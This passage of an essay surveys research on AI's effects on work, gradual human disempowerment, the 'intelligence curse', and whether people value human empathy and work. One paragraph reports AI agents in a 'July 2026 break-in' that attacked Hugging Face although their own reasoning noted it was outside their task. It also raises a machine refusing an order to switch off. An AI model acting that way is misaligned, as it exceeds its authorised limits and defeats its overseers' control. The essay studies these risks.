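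Having different abilities from people is also distinct from having different motives. An X-ray machine has abilities that doctors lack and wants nothing, so it extends what a doctor can do. A sniffer dog also has abilities that people lack, but it wants food and play, which its handler has to provide. A new colleague with the same abilities as the existing staff competes with them, but wants enough pay to live on. An AI system that can do everything the colleague does but wants nothing is the closest substitute, because its owner can keep cutting its price until it only just covers the cost of running it. So if machines' abilities become more like ours, their lack of wants, which reassures Thiel, will make them harder to compete with.

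In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model an economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for some workers. As in Restrepo's model, these workers can charge no more than AI would cost for the same work, so their wages fall as AI gets more productive and cheaper, regardless of how many of them it has displaced. Wages rise faster than national income for people who build AI, and at the same rate as national income for people such as nurses, whose work AI neither does nor needs.

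### Whether firms and governments can steer AI

Acemoglu argues that firms and governments can choose to develop AI that complements people. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technological change, of which only the creation of new tasks for people is always pro-worker. The others can lower some workers' pay, as automating expert tasks does.

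Acemoglu made the same case in a July 2026 essay, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). One of his examples is a tool that predicts where students will struggle, so that a teacher can help them. He thinks the market builds too few such tools, partly because of self-fulfilling expectations. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* reports that businesses plan for automation because they expect technology companies to offer nothing else, and that the companies build automation because they expect businesses to want it. Acemoglu proposes taxing labour and capital at the same rate, subsidising demonstration projects, taxing digital advertising and creating a market for high-quality data. He admits that none of these is a "silver bullet policy" and puts more weight on changing how people think about AI.

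He also expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. That forecast may prove too low if AI agents keep improving at their recent pace, although their weakness at open-ended work supports his caution. He argues that steering AI is still urgent under this forecast, because poorly directed AI can do harm without being very capable. Infobae describes what he calls "so-so technologies", which raise a firm's profits but do little for the economy. An example is an automated customer service line that costs a firm less than its staff did but serves customers no better.

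Joshua Gans, who worked on the model with Athey, shares the wish for more equal outcomes but writes in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he does not know what pro-worker AI is. This is a serious problem for anyone writing a subsidy rule, because a general-purpose AI model can help a teacher in one school and replace a teacher in another. Fahn and colleagues add that the same technology can lead to good or bad jobs, depending on how firms organise work and pay. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for governments to plan, because those effects depend on millions of business decisions.

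Policies to help workers can also conflict. Acemoglu and colleagues want stronger antitrust enforcement, partly so new companies can offer different kinds of AI. But in Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI and sells less of it, so workers who compete with AI lose less pay. Breaking up the monopoly would increase total output but lower those workers' wages further unless the government compensated them.

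Jackson and Kanik show that, where AI raises total output, taxes on the winners can leave every group of workers better off. In the first example, however, the company gains 5 and the worker loses 20, so no transfer between them could make up for the loss. A tax of slightly more than 5 on the machine would keep the worker in the job and prevent the waste. But if the machine cost 8, it would be the better choice, and a tax large enough to keep the worker would do harm. The government could tell the two cases apart only if it knew how much the worker's effort costs, which even the employer can only estimate.

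Some advocates of steering would rely less on government. Unger and Narayanan, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, reject the idea that AI naturally favours automation and propose research on agents designed to work with people. They want the market to drive this change and report that a small but growing number of businesses are interested after disappointing attempts at full automation. That could work while people still contribute something that AI lacks. *Steering Technological Progress*, a paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, recommends steering only for the short term and building new economic systems for the long term.

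## The case that people could lose control of their lives without any machine wanting it

In Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap, people whom machines can replace lose their bargaining power at work and then in politics. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that such a loss of influence could become permanent, and could end in human extinction, even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system tries to seize power.

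### Why institutions serve people

Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though history has many terrible exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The institutions also can't run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, fairly capable and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more for people than deliberate steering, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

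If machines supply the labour and thought, institutions will depend on people less. People will also find it harder to steer institutions deliberately, since a strike does little harm to a factory that can run without the strikers. Institutions also reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards. A failure in one institution can then spread to others. By the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and some may be unable to feed themselves.

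Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example from the economy. The farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it mostly work for their own benefit. They serve customers because customers have money, and most customers have money because they work. If labour's share of income fell towards zero, as it does in Restrepo's model, producers would serve whoever owned the machines.

Competition could also take people out of decisions. If one retailer has a manager approve every purchase while its rival lets an AI agent buy within seconds, the rival will often get the better price. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless car, which has to avoid an accident without waiting for a person to decide. They point out that giving a system this much autonomy reduces human control over it.

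In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher version, machines outbid people for land and energy, as in Korinek's model, and people can't afford necessities.

Governments have also needed people for a productive economy and a motivated army, which gave them a reason to educate their citizens and extend their political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from drones would have less reason to make those investments. Its citizens might also struggle to follow what it was doing if AI drafted the laws and people needed AI to interpret them.

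The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas, customs and art have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that killed everyone who held it would die out with them. If AI systems can create, recommend and respond to culture by themselves, a harmful ideology might spread with few human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations with Sydney went viral and ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But Sydney went viral because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture can spread without people.

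### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the owners of machines to pay everyone an income would only shift the burden from the economy to the state. Suppose most adults in a country live on a monthly government payment. They would have an income, but they would depend more on the government treating them well. It would have less reason to do so because it would no longer need their taxes, and it could silence a critic by stopping the payment.

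A government that regulated what AI systems may say, to protect its citizens from manipulation, would gain more power over what those citizens hear. Companies could use their profits to shape laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A country that limited AI to preserve its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that didn't, and the more money the limits cost companies, the harder they would try to get around them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think such limits will mostly buy time and will need international agreement to work.

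Kulveit and colleagues are right that people can't count on one institution to correct another. But the tobacco example also supports the opposite view. Doctors, campaigners and governments eventually cut smoking sharply in many countries, although the industry had far more money than its critics. Kulveit and colleagues need a reason to expect that people will fail to do something similar with AI. Their best one is that AI could replace voters, officials and journalists, whereas tobacco companies never replaced the ones who turned against them.

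### States that live on oil

Some governments get most of their money from oil rather than from their citizens' work. Many of them have done worse than countries with more varied economies at improving ordinary people's lives, a pattern social scientists call the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the owners of advanced AI to these governments. Like oil, AI takes immense capital to produce, and a few companies and governments are likely to control it. Drago and Laine expect those in control to lose their reason to invest in people.

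Governments could lose their financial reason to fund schools. Suppose a government spends 10 on schools, which raises the pupils' future wages by a total of 30. If it taxes wages at 40%, it gets 12 back, so the schools pay for themselves. Now suppose machines do most of the valuable work and the same schooling raises wages by only 10. The government gets back 4, so it loses money on the schools, though it may still fund them because voters want them or because ministers think it is right.

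Drago and Laine expect companies to go through a similar change. Managers will hire fewer beginners, because AI can do their work cheaply, and will then lay off people at higher and higher levels until only the top executives remain. Some boards might eventually replace the executives with AI too. Drago and Laine admit that this last step is their most speculative, and that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the earlier steps.

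Their best case is a much richer and more unequal version of Norway, where oil money gives everyone a high standard of living. Even then, they think people would lose something important, because nobody without capital could hope to change much beyond their own social circle. A powerful person's position might depend on having had an uncle at an AI company, much as a medieval lord's depended on an ancestor who fought in the right battle.

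*Institutions and place* (Orihuela, 2017) reports a growing consensus that natural resources have mixed effects on development, and that institutions largely explain why the effects differ. Norway, for example, was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Countries that have strong courts, free elections and honest officials before AI takes over most work could therefore do much better than the term "resource curse" suggests.

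But the comparison with oil states may also be too reassuring. Oil can replace taxes, but even the richest oil state still needs people to guard its palaces and process passport applications, so it has to keep at least its soldiers and officials loyal. A government with sufficiently advanced AI might not need people for this work or have to keep them loyal.

### When nobody refuses an order

Machines' lack of human motives matters most when it comes to refusing orders. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd because she can imagine how the victims' families would feel, or because her brother might be among them. A clerk may deliberately misplace an unjust order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this human discretion restrains even dictators, who need people to run their security services. Replacing those people with machines that have no concern for the victims removes the restraint, unless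 somebody builds a substitute into the machines.

Suppose a minister wants to freeze a journalist's bank account illegally. The order has to pass through five people, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing. All five comply about 33% of the time. If machines that never refuse replace four of them, the order gets through 80% of the time. If machines replace all five, it always gets through. This can happen without anyone building an evil machine, since each replacement might have been a sensible way to save money.

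Developers could train the machines to refuse such orders. But if all five machines were copies of one system with a 20% chance of refusing, they would probably all reach the same decision. The order would then get through 80% of the time, even though each machine is as likely to refuse as the person it replaced. Five people with different upbringings and friends offer some protection because they are less likely to all decide the same way.

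A machine could also be better than people at refusing illegal orders. Many officials and soldiers have carried out atrocious orders, and a system that rejected illegal orders every time would have stopped them. Human discretion lets a decent clerk refuse an unlawful order, but it also lets a prejudiced one refuse a lawful application. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI officials might be less corrupt.

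Whoever controls an AI system may also control what it refuses to do. A ruler who wants more obedient soldiers has to persuade, frighten or replace thousands of them, and some will tell others, but a few engineers could change an AI system's instructions in one night. A system may also recognise that an action is wrong and still take it. In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task, and many attacked it anyway. Refusal also conflicts with another safeguard, because a machine that can reject its operators' orders might reject an order to switch off.

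Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier. A coup would need fewer people's cooperation, but software could restrict who may command an AI army more tightly than custom restricts generals today.

They describe a quieter form of refusal in the market for talent. Rich investors and companies struggle to turn money into results because exceptional people are rare, hard to recognise and often committed to their own projects. A great mathematician may care about beautiful proofs and refuse to check accounting software, even for a fortune. Her preference limits what the rich can buy, even if she has no political aims. An AI mathematician would check the software, and its owner could run a thousand copies.

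### Handing over everyday decisions

People can also give up control in their private lives, one conversation at a time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain list Anthropic as their affiliation, and their two co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

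They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly tell this person that the area is scrubland. It might pressure them into thinking that economic needs outweigh the forest, when they care more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

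A transcript rarely reveals someone's deepest values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. Asking Claude who is in the right in a quarrel creates some of that potential, even if its answer matches what the user would have concluded alone. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

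| What AI may distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | User leaves moral judgments to AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | User leaves many decisions to AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also counts conversations with only moderate potential. The percentages are small, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

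Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and regretted it because the messages didn't sound like them. Others confronted supposed conspirators after Claude confirmed their suspicions. Users usually asked for these judgments and scripts themselves, and few objected to Claude's answers.

Users also tended to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of favourable ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trains its AI to win good ratings could therefore teach it to take over people's decisions without anyone intending it.

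Sharma and colleagues tested how training might affect disempowering answers, using the kind of model that scores an assistant's answers during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. Picking the highest-scoring answers didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. That is better than users' ratings would suggest, but it also means developers can't rely on ordinary training to solve the problem.

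The study can't show how much control people are losing overall. It analyzes conversations one by one, so it misses anyone who regrets following Claude's advice but never returns to say so. It also covers only one company's assistant. Because it doesn't compare users with similar people who had no AI, it can't show whether someone who asks Claude about leaving a partner would otherwise have received better or worse advice. The AI's ratings were within one level of people's ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so many mild cases could still have been rated moderate.

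Disempowerment potential also rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also stress that following advice isn't always a loss. Patients give doctors a lot of power over them and often benefit. The researchers worry partly about what happens when such habits reach the workplace. They expect people to compete with teams of people and AI before competing with AI alone. If those teams are faster but their work no longer reflects what their human members value, competition will spread that kind of work anyway.

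### Losing the ability to check

People who rely on AI may lose skills, but they don't always lose control as a result. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go wherever they like using GPS. Skills matter for control when people need them to understand a situation or to tell whether they got what they wanted. A mayor who can't read a budget has to trust whoever wrote it, whether that is an accountant or an AI system.

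*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how an organisation could lose such skills without noticing. AI produces work that looks good, so managers conclude they need fewer people. They hire fewer beginners, while the remaining experts spend much of their time checking the AI's work. Years later, the experts leave and nobody has trained to replace them. The organisation may still run smoothly until something unusual breaks and nobody understands the system well enough to repair it.

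Rohde brings together other people's research and does not measure skill loss. One study he uses is a 2025 trial by METR, in which experienced software developers worked on large projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The trial measured speed, so it is not evidence that the developers lost any skill, and the tools have improved greatly since. But it suggests that people can misjudge what AI is doing for them, which would make a slow loss of skill harder to detect.

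### How much time people have

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread slowly through society and that people will remain in control of it.

There are good reasons to expect delays in adopting AI. A hospital that buys an AI system to read scans also has to connect it to old records, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. A more intelligent system wouldn't make any of this much faster. People can also control something that is more capable than they are. Shareholders who couldn't design an engine can dismiss the board of a car company, and a bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without knowing what its employees are thinking. If AI spreads over decades, people will have time to develop similar controls for it and to learn from small failures.

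This is a strong reply to anyone who expects people to lose control within a few years. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is gradual. A firm that takes 20 years to replace its managers with AI still replaces them, and a second signature offers little protection once another copy of the same AI provides it. Extra time helps only if people use it, and slow changes are easy to ignore. But societies do learn, and Kulveit and colleagues note that people have gradually become more aware of email scams and addictive social media. They worry that AI will create new dangers faster than people can get used to them, and slow diffusion would reduce that worry.

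*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will progress uninterrupted while people lose power. Their loss of power might itself interrupt that progress. Millions of angry, unemployed voters could elect a government that restricts AI, and a slump could cut off the investment that AI companies depend on. People would have the most influence early in the process, when companies still needed their labour and governments still needed their taxes.

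### Votes, laws and ownership

People who aren't needed as workers can still have power. Most pensioners have stopped working, but politicians in many democracies hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. Drago and Laine include this kind of power in their two reasons why powerful organisations care about people. One is people's effect on who stays in office, including through voting, and the other is the return people offer through taxes or profits.

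The law also protects people who produce nothing. A rich heir who has never worked can collect dividends because courts will enforce his claim as a shareholder. Courts could do the same for every citizen who owned a share of the machines.

But pensioners have children and grandchildren who work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and a government that ignored the pensioners' votes would also have to deal with those relatives. Votes and legal rights also depend on officials to count ballots fairly and on police officers to enforce judgments against powerful people. If AI systems did those jobs, voters would need to be sure that nobody could secretly change how the systems worked. Pensioners' power is therefore good evidence that people can do well without working, but weaker evidence that they would do well in a society where hardly anyone works.

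Ownership may protect people better than government payments, because a government would usually find it harder to seize someone's shares than to stop a benefit. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing wealth with everyone after AGI. Trammell and Ho think the question of how to share wealth will matter even if many well-paid jobs remain, because inequality could still increase greatly.

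Small owners may not keep their share for long, though. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell cites the economist Thomas Piketty's observation that rich people's capital tends to grow faster than poor people's. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, partly because a large fund can hire better managers. Suppose the public and a group of billionaires each own half of a country's capital and reinvest everything they earn. If the public earns 4% a year and the billionaires earn 7%, the public's wealth will grow sevenfold in 50 years, but its share will fall to about 19%.

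One national fund could avoid some of this disadvantage, since it would be large enough to hire the best managers. But it would also give whoever ran the government control over a great deal of wealth, which is the shift of burden that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Dividing ownership among millions of people would avoid that concentration but leave each owner less able to hire good managers.

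Ownership can also stop giving people power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Even giving people generous shares in today's companies might not protect them if AI created entirely new industries. Drago and Laine doubt that such a distribution will happen. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice.

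### What capable tools let people do

AI can also give people more control over their lives. A driverless taxi lets a blind person, who couldn't drive anyway, go out alone. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask an AI assistant to explain an eviction notice and draft a reply. Drago and Laine point out that AI already makes it easier to start a company, because a small team can do more without hiring anyone. All of these people can decide what to do with the tool without understanding how it works.

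Better tools could also strengthen people's collective influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and work fast enough to keep up with other machines. A delegate might read every planning application in a city and alert residents to the few that would affect them. Most residents don't have time to read the applications themselves, so they would gain influence they don't have now.

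These gains are more secure when people use AI to do something for themselves than when they use it against somebody else. The blind passenger still reaches the shops if everyone else has a driverless taxi too. But the tenant's landlord can also use AI, and may be able to pay for a better system. The tenant will understand the eviction notice better than before but may still be more likely to lose the flat.

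## Do people want work done by someone who cares?

A tenant facing eviction wants to keep the flat and probably doesn't mind whether a lawyer or a machine drafts the reply. If the tenant's father were dying, it might matter a great deal whether a person or a machine sat beside his bed.

Positions on machines without motives differ over whether customers want work done by someone who cares. Employers have a reason to prefer such machines, because they spend money on bonuses and supervision to manage workers' motives. But a customer may be paying for those same motives. If a patient wants a visitor who cares how he is, a machine without motives can't provide that, however capable it is. In Yango's formula, r would stay below 1 for that kind of work. If customers want only the result, the machine's lack of motives is no disadvantage to its owner.

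### When the provider is part of the product

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would remain if machines could do every useful task better than people. Apart from comparative advantage, he sees two limits that could hold back automation. Preference limits apply where customers would rather have a person do the work, and moral limits apply where people believe a person ought to do it.

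Some preferences for human work are aesthetic. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire both the ceiling and the fact that a man painted it, and some buyers of hand-tailored suits similarly value the fact that a person made them. Other preferences concern achievement. Crowds pay to watch sprinters, even though a motorbike is faster, because they want to see how fast a person can run.

The preference for empathy is the one closest to the question of motives. Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels from feeling it with them. Machines have become good at understanding feelings, and some can tell a smile of real joy from a polite one. He sees no progress toward machines that share feelings and expects none unless somebody builds a conscious one. Someone near the end of their life may want another person to feel some of what they are going through, and better care from a machine would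 not provide that.

He also warns professionals not to take too much comfort from this, though doctors, lawyers and teachers often claim that their work depends on personal contact. Many shoppers gave up friendly cashiers for automated checkouts, and many taxpayers gave up their accountants for software, because the contact had only been a way to get something else.

Only work valued for its empathy requires the provider to care about the customer. A sprinter may run only for prize money, and a tailor may dislike everyone he measures. People who value their work want a person to do it, whatever the motive. So a machine that somehow came to care about people might compete with a nurse, but it still couldn't win an Olympic medal.

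### Chess after Deep Blue

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM computer. He wondered whether professional tournaments and their sponsors would survive if everyone thought the world's best player was a machine. He put his hopes in teams of one person and one machine, often called centaurs, which he expected to beat a machine playing alone. For a while, optimists saw these teams as a model for work in general.

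In 2017, AlphaZero played chess against itself for about a day, then beat the best existing chess program over 100 games without losing one. A human partner may no longer add anything to a machine's play.

Ordinary chess did much better than centaur chess, and by the end of 2022 it was more popular than at any time since 1972, when the American Bobby Fischer played the Soviet champion Boris Spassky for the world title. If spectators had mainly wanted good moves, they would have switched to watching programs play each other.

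Chess players therefore lost their value as contributors to good moves but kept it as performers. Centaur chess is weak evidence that people and machines make lasting partners, because the partnership was so short. But crowds still watch people play, which counts against the view that people become worthless wherever machines surpass them.

The loss is probably the better guide to most jobs. A company hires an accountant to get correct accounts, not to watch the work being done. Chess players are also protected by a rule against consulting programs during tournaments. Few occupations have a similar rule, and an accountant who refused to use software would soon lose clients.

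### Sympathy from a person or a machine

Psychologists have tested the preference for human empathy by changing only what people believe about who is writing to them. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine such studies with 6,282 people. In one, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. Some thought another participant was writing it and others thought an AI was, but an AI wrote every reply.

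Across the studies, people who believed a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and they had more positive and fewer negative feelings. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, as Susskind's distinction would predict. People who suspected that AI had helped the supposed human author felt less supported.

The effect was modest, at 0.34 standard deviations in the study with the 60-second wait, which had 725 participants. At that size, a random person who believed the author was human would give a higher rating than a random person who didn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study as a class project with 272 people and a different AI model, and found an effect of 0.47. But Zhao's text and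 statistical output give different average ratings, so the replication adds only a little confidence.

These people benefited from falsely believing that the author was human. A business could create the same belief by lying. Anyone selling real human sympathy would need a way to prove that it comes from a human, which is easy at a bedside but hard in a text message.

In those experiments, the researchers decided which label each person saw. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose and labelled the replies honestly. Participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI" and rated it.

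| Study | Who wrote the human replies | How often people chose the human deck | AI's lead in ratings, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Crisis responders and other highly rated writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |

People leaned towards the human deck but preferred the AI's replies when they chose them. In the first two studies, they also thought the AI had put in more effort. The AI's advantage was much smaller against skilled writers, so part of its advantage in those studies came from being compared with students. Wenger and colleagues report the same overall pattern across four studies, the last of which used good and bad experiences from people's own lives.

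A preference of 57% is weak support for the claim that machines can't replace people. At that rate, people pick the human deck 11 or 12 times out of 20, instead of the 10 expected if they had no preference, and both decks are free. A person's time usually costs more than a chatbot's, so many of those choices might change if people had to pay the difference. However, The Jerusalem Post's *Study* reports that participants were willing to wait days for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

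Better wording may also make up for the lack of a human author. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt equally heard whether a person or an AI had replied to them, even though they knew which it was.

### What buyers pay for

People can praise human work without giving up anything for it, so experiments with real money are more informative. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 Americans to read the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants knew this, and the other half thought Brown had written it. All participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

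Readers who knew that an AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and about two seconds of typing, which chance could easily explain. The AI label made no significant difference to what people would pay, even among the roughly 37% of participants who said they valued human writing more highly.

But by then the readers were in the middle of the story and may have just wanted to know how it ended. Their money also didn't go to a writer, so readers who wanted to support human authors couldn't.

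In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market in which the money did go to the maker. Across three studies with 1,025 people, human designers improved simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI system designed competing games by giving the same agent a single instruction. Buyers stated how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play an improved game for at least a minute instead of the original.

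In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. Professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also did worse than the AI. This counts against the claim that people will keep the work of deciding what to make, because the AI made better choices than the designers about how to change each game. However, the researchers had told it to make the games creative and fun.

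Some buyers saw labels showing whether a human or an AI had designed each game, and others didn't. Buyers without labels couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart, so the labels gave the others new information. Across all the studies, buyers without labels offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human designers' games, and buyers with labels offered 6.0 cents more. That 0.8-cent difference is too small to be evidence that buyers prefer human designers. Telling buyers that a human designer would receive their money made no difference either.

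This is good evidence that people are not generally willing to pay for human involvement, but it covers a narrow case. The human designers also used AI, so buyers were comparing a person using AI to AI alone. Buyers never met the designers and spent only about a minute on most games. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that familiarity with a particular maker might matter more than a label, and that their results may not extend to star musicians or writers.

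Beliefs about the maker seem to matter for art that people love. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), 9,152 people looked at 50 pictures, some of them AI-made. They were 22 percentage points more likely to think a human had made their favourite than their other judgments and the picture's general appearance would predict. The effect was similar when an AI had made the favourite. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes listeners changing their minds about a song when they learn that it is AI-generated. It also reports that the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel in March 2026 over concerns that AI had helped write it.

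But much creative work is not art in this sense. Stanford GSB describes an online image marketplace where a typical buyer might be a blogger who needs an illustration or a business that needs a picture for a pamphlet. Such buyers have little reason to care who made the picture, as long as it suits the page.

### Whether enough quality outweighs the human touch

Restrepo doubts that the human touch can protect any work for good. He thinks it makes a therapist more expensive to replace, but not irreplaceable. He imagines an AI system that performs as well as the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on seeing a person. He also asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a far better medical system because it lacked the human touch.

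Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine any amount of compute replacing an athlete, because people value sport for human struggle, achievement and connection. They add that this may not be a serious problem for Restrepo's account of growth, since an economy could grow without limit even if people still did some of the work.

Each side chose examples that support its view. The parent wants a cure, and the crowd wants to watch people compete. Therapy can resemble either case, depending on what the patient wants. A patient who wants her panic attacks to stop may gladly use a machine that succeeds more often than a human therapist, but one who wants another person to be moved by what happened to her may not.

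Most customers probably want both good work and a person who cares, so their choice depends on how much the quality differs. Suppose a patient values a human doctor's presence at 50, and an AI system's diagnosis is worth 30 more to them than the doctor's. The patient chooses the doctor. If the AI improves until its diagnosis is worth 80 more, the patient switches, even though they still value the doctor's presence at 50.

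Tastes can also change. People who have confided in chatbots since childhood might care less about having a human listener. Susskind suggests that listeners could come to value music because a machine composed it, drawing on more human experience than any one composer could have. Tastes could instead move towards human work. Abel and Johnson compare the present with the period when factories spread and the Arts and Crafts movement revived interest in how people made things. Handmade goods still sell at a premium, but most people buy factory-made furniture.

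### How many people this could employ

The number of jobs depends on whether one person can serve many customers at once. A million chess fans can watch the same game, so 20 players could satisfy all of them. If a million lonely people each wanted an hour of someone's company every week, they would need about 28,600 companions working 35 hours a week. A preference for human empathy could therefore create far more jobs than a preference for human achievement, even if both were equally strong.

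Pay for work that customers want only from people depends on how much customers spend on it as they get richer. Suppose ten people do this work and together earn 10 of an economy's total income of 100. Machines then raise total income to 1,000. If customers still spend a tenth of total income on this work, the ten people share 100 and earn ten times as much as before. If customers still spend only 10, the workers earn no more than before, and their share of total income falls from 10% to 1%.

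People who lose other jobs would also look for this kind of work. If 50 people ended up doing it, they would earn 2 each in the first case, still twice the old wage, but only 0.2 each in the second. In Restrepo's model, competition from compute limits wages even in work that people still do. That limit would not apply to work that no amount of compute could replace, but people would still compete with each other for it.

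The demand must also come from people who can pay. If most income went to the owners of machines, much of this work might consist of looking after the owners.

People who lose their jobs might spend more time caring for elderly parents or sick friends, who would get the kind of attention that a machine couldn't give. This would preserve an important human role, but the carers wouldn't earn a wage.

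People may likewise go on making things for their own satisfaction. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experimental market, 81% of designers were at least moderately proud of their games, and at the start of the design task 92% would have paid to do it rather than skip it. Thompson and colleagues suggest that, as people's basic needs are met, they may look to work for creative expression and learning. But these are things workers want, and the buyers in the experiment showed no sign of wanting to pay extra for them.

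### A person to answer for the decision

Moral limits on using machines don't depend on what the customer prefers. Other citizens might believe that only a person should send someone to prison, even if the defendant would be happy with a quick and accurate machine. Some philosophers think that a machine can copy moral judgment but not exercise it. Others point to solidarity between a judge and a defendant who are both rational beings, or argue that only a person can be responsible for a decision.

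These reasons require people to do very different amounts of work. Judgment here means more than knowing what each outcome is worth, because the judge has to weigh the case herself. Solidarity also takes more than knowing what outcomes are worth. Responsibility may require only a person's name on a form.

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 benefits applications a day. If an official needs 20 minutes to review each one properly, the office needs about 42 officials working eight hours a day. If one official signs them all, she has about 29 seconds for each. Either arrangement would satisfy a law that required only a person's approval, but the lone official would get the blame for mistakes she had no time to find.

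Even the 42 officials might stop reading carefully. If the machine makes one mistake in every 500 applications, each official will see one about once a month. The buyer who stopped investigating suppliers once the AI was good enough had the same problem. A law could require written reasons for each decision or limit how many an official may approve in a day. Managers could also insert deliberate mistakes to check that officials are reading. Measures like these would make officials do real work before signing, but they would make every decision slower and more expensive.

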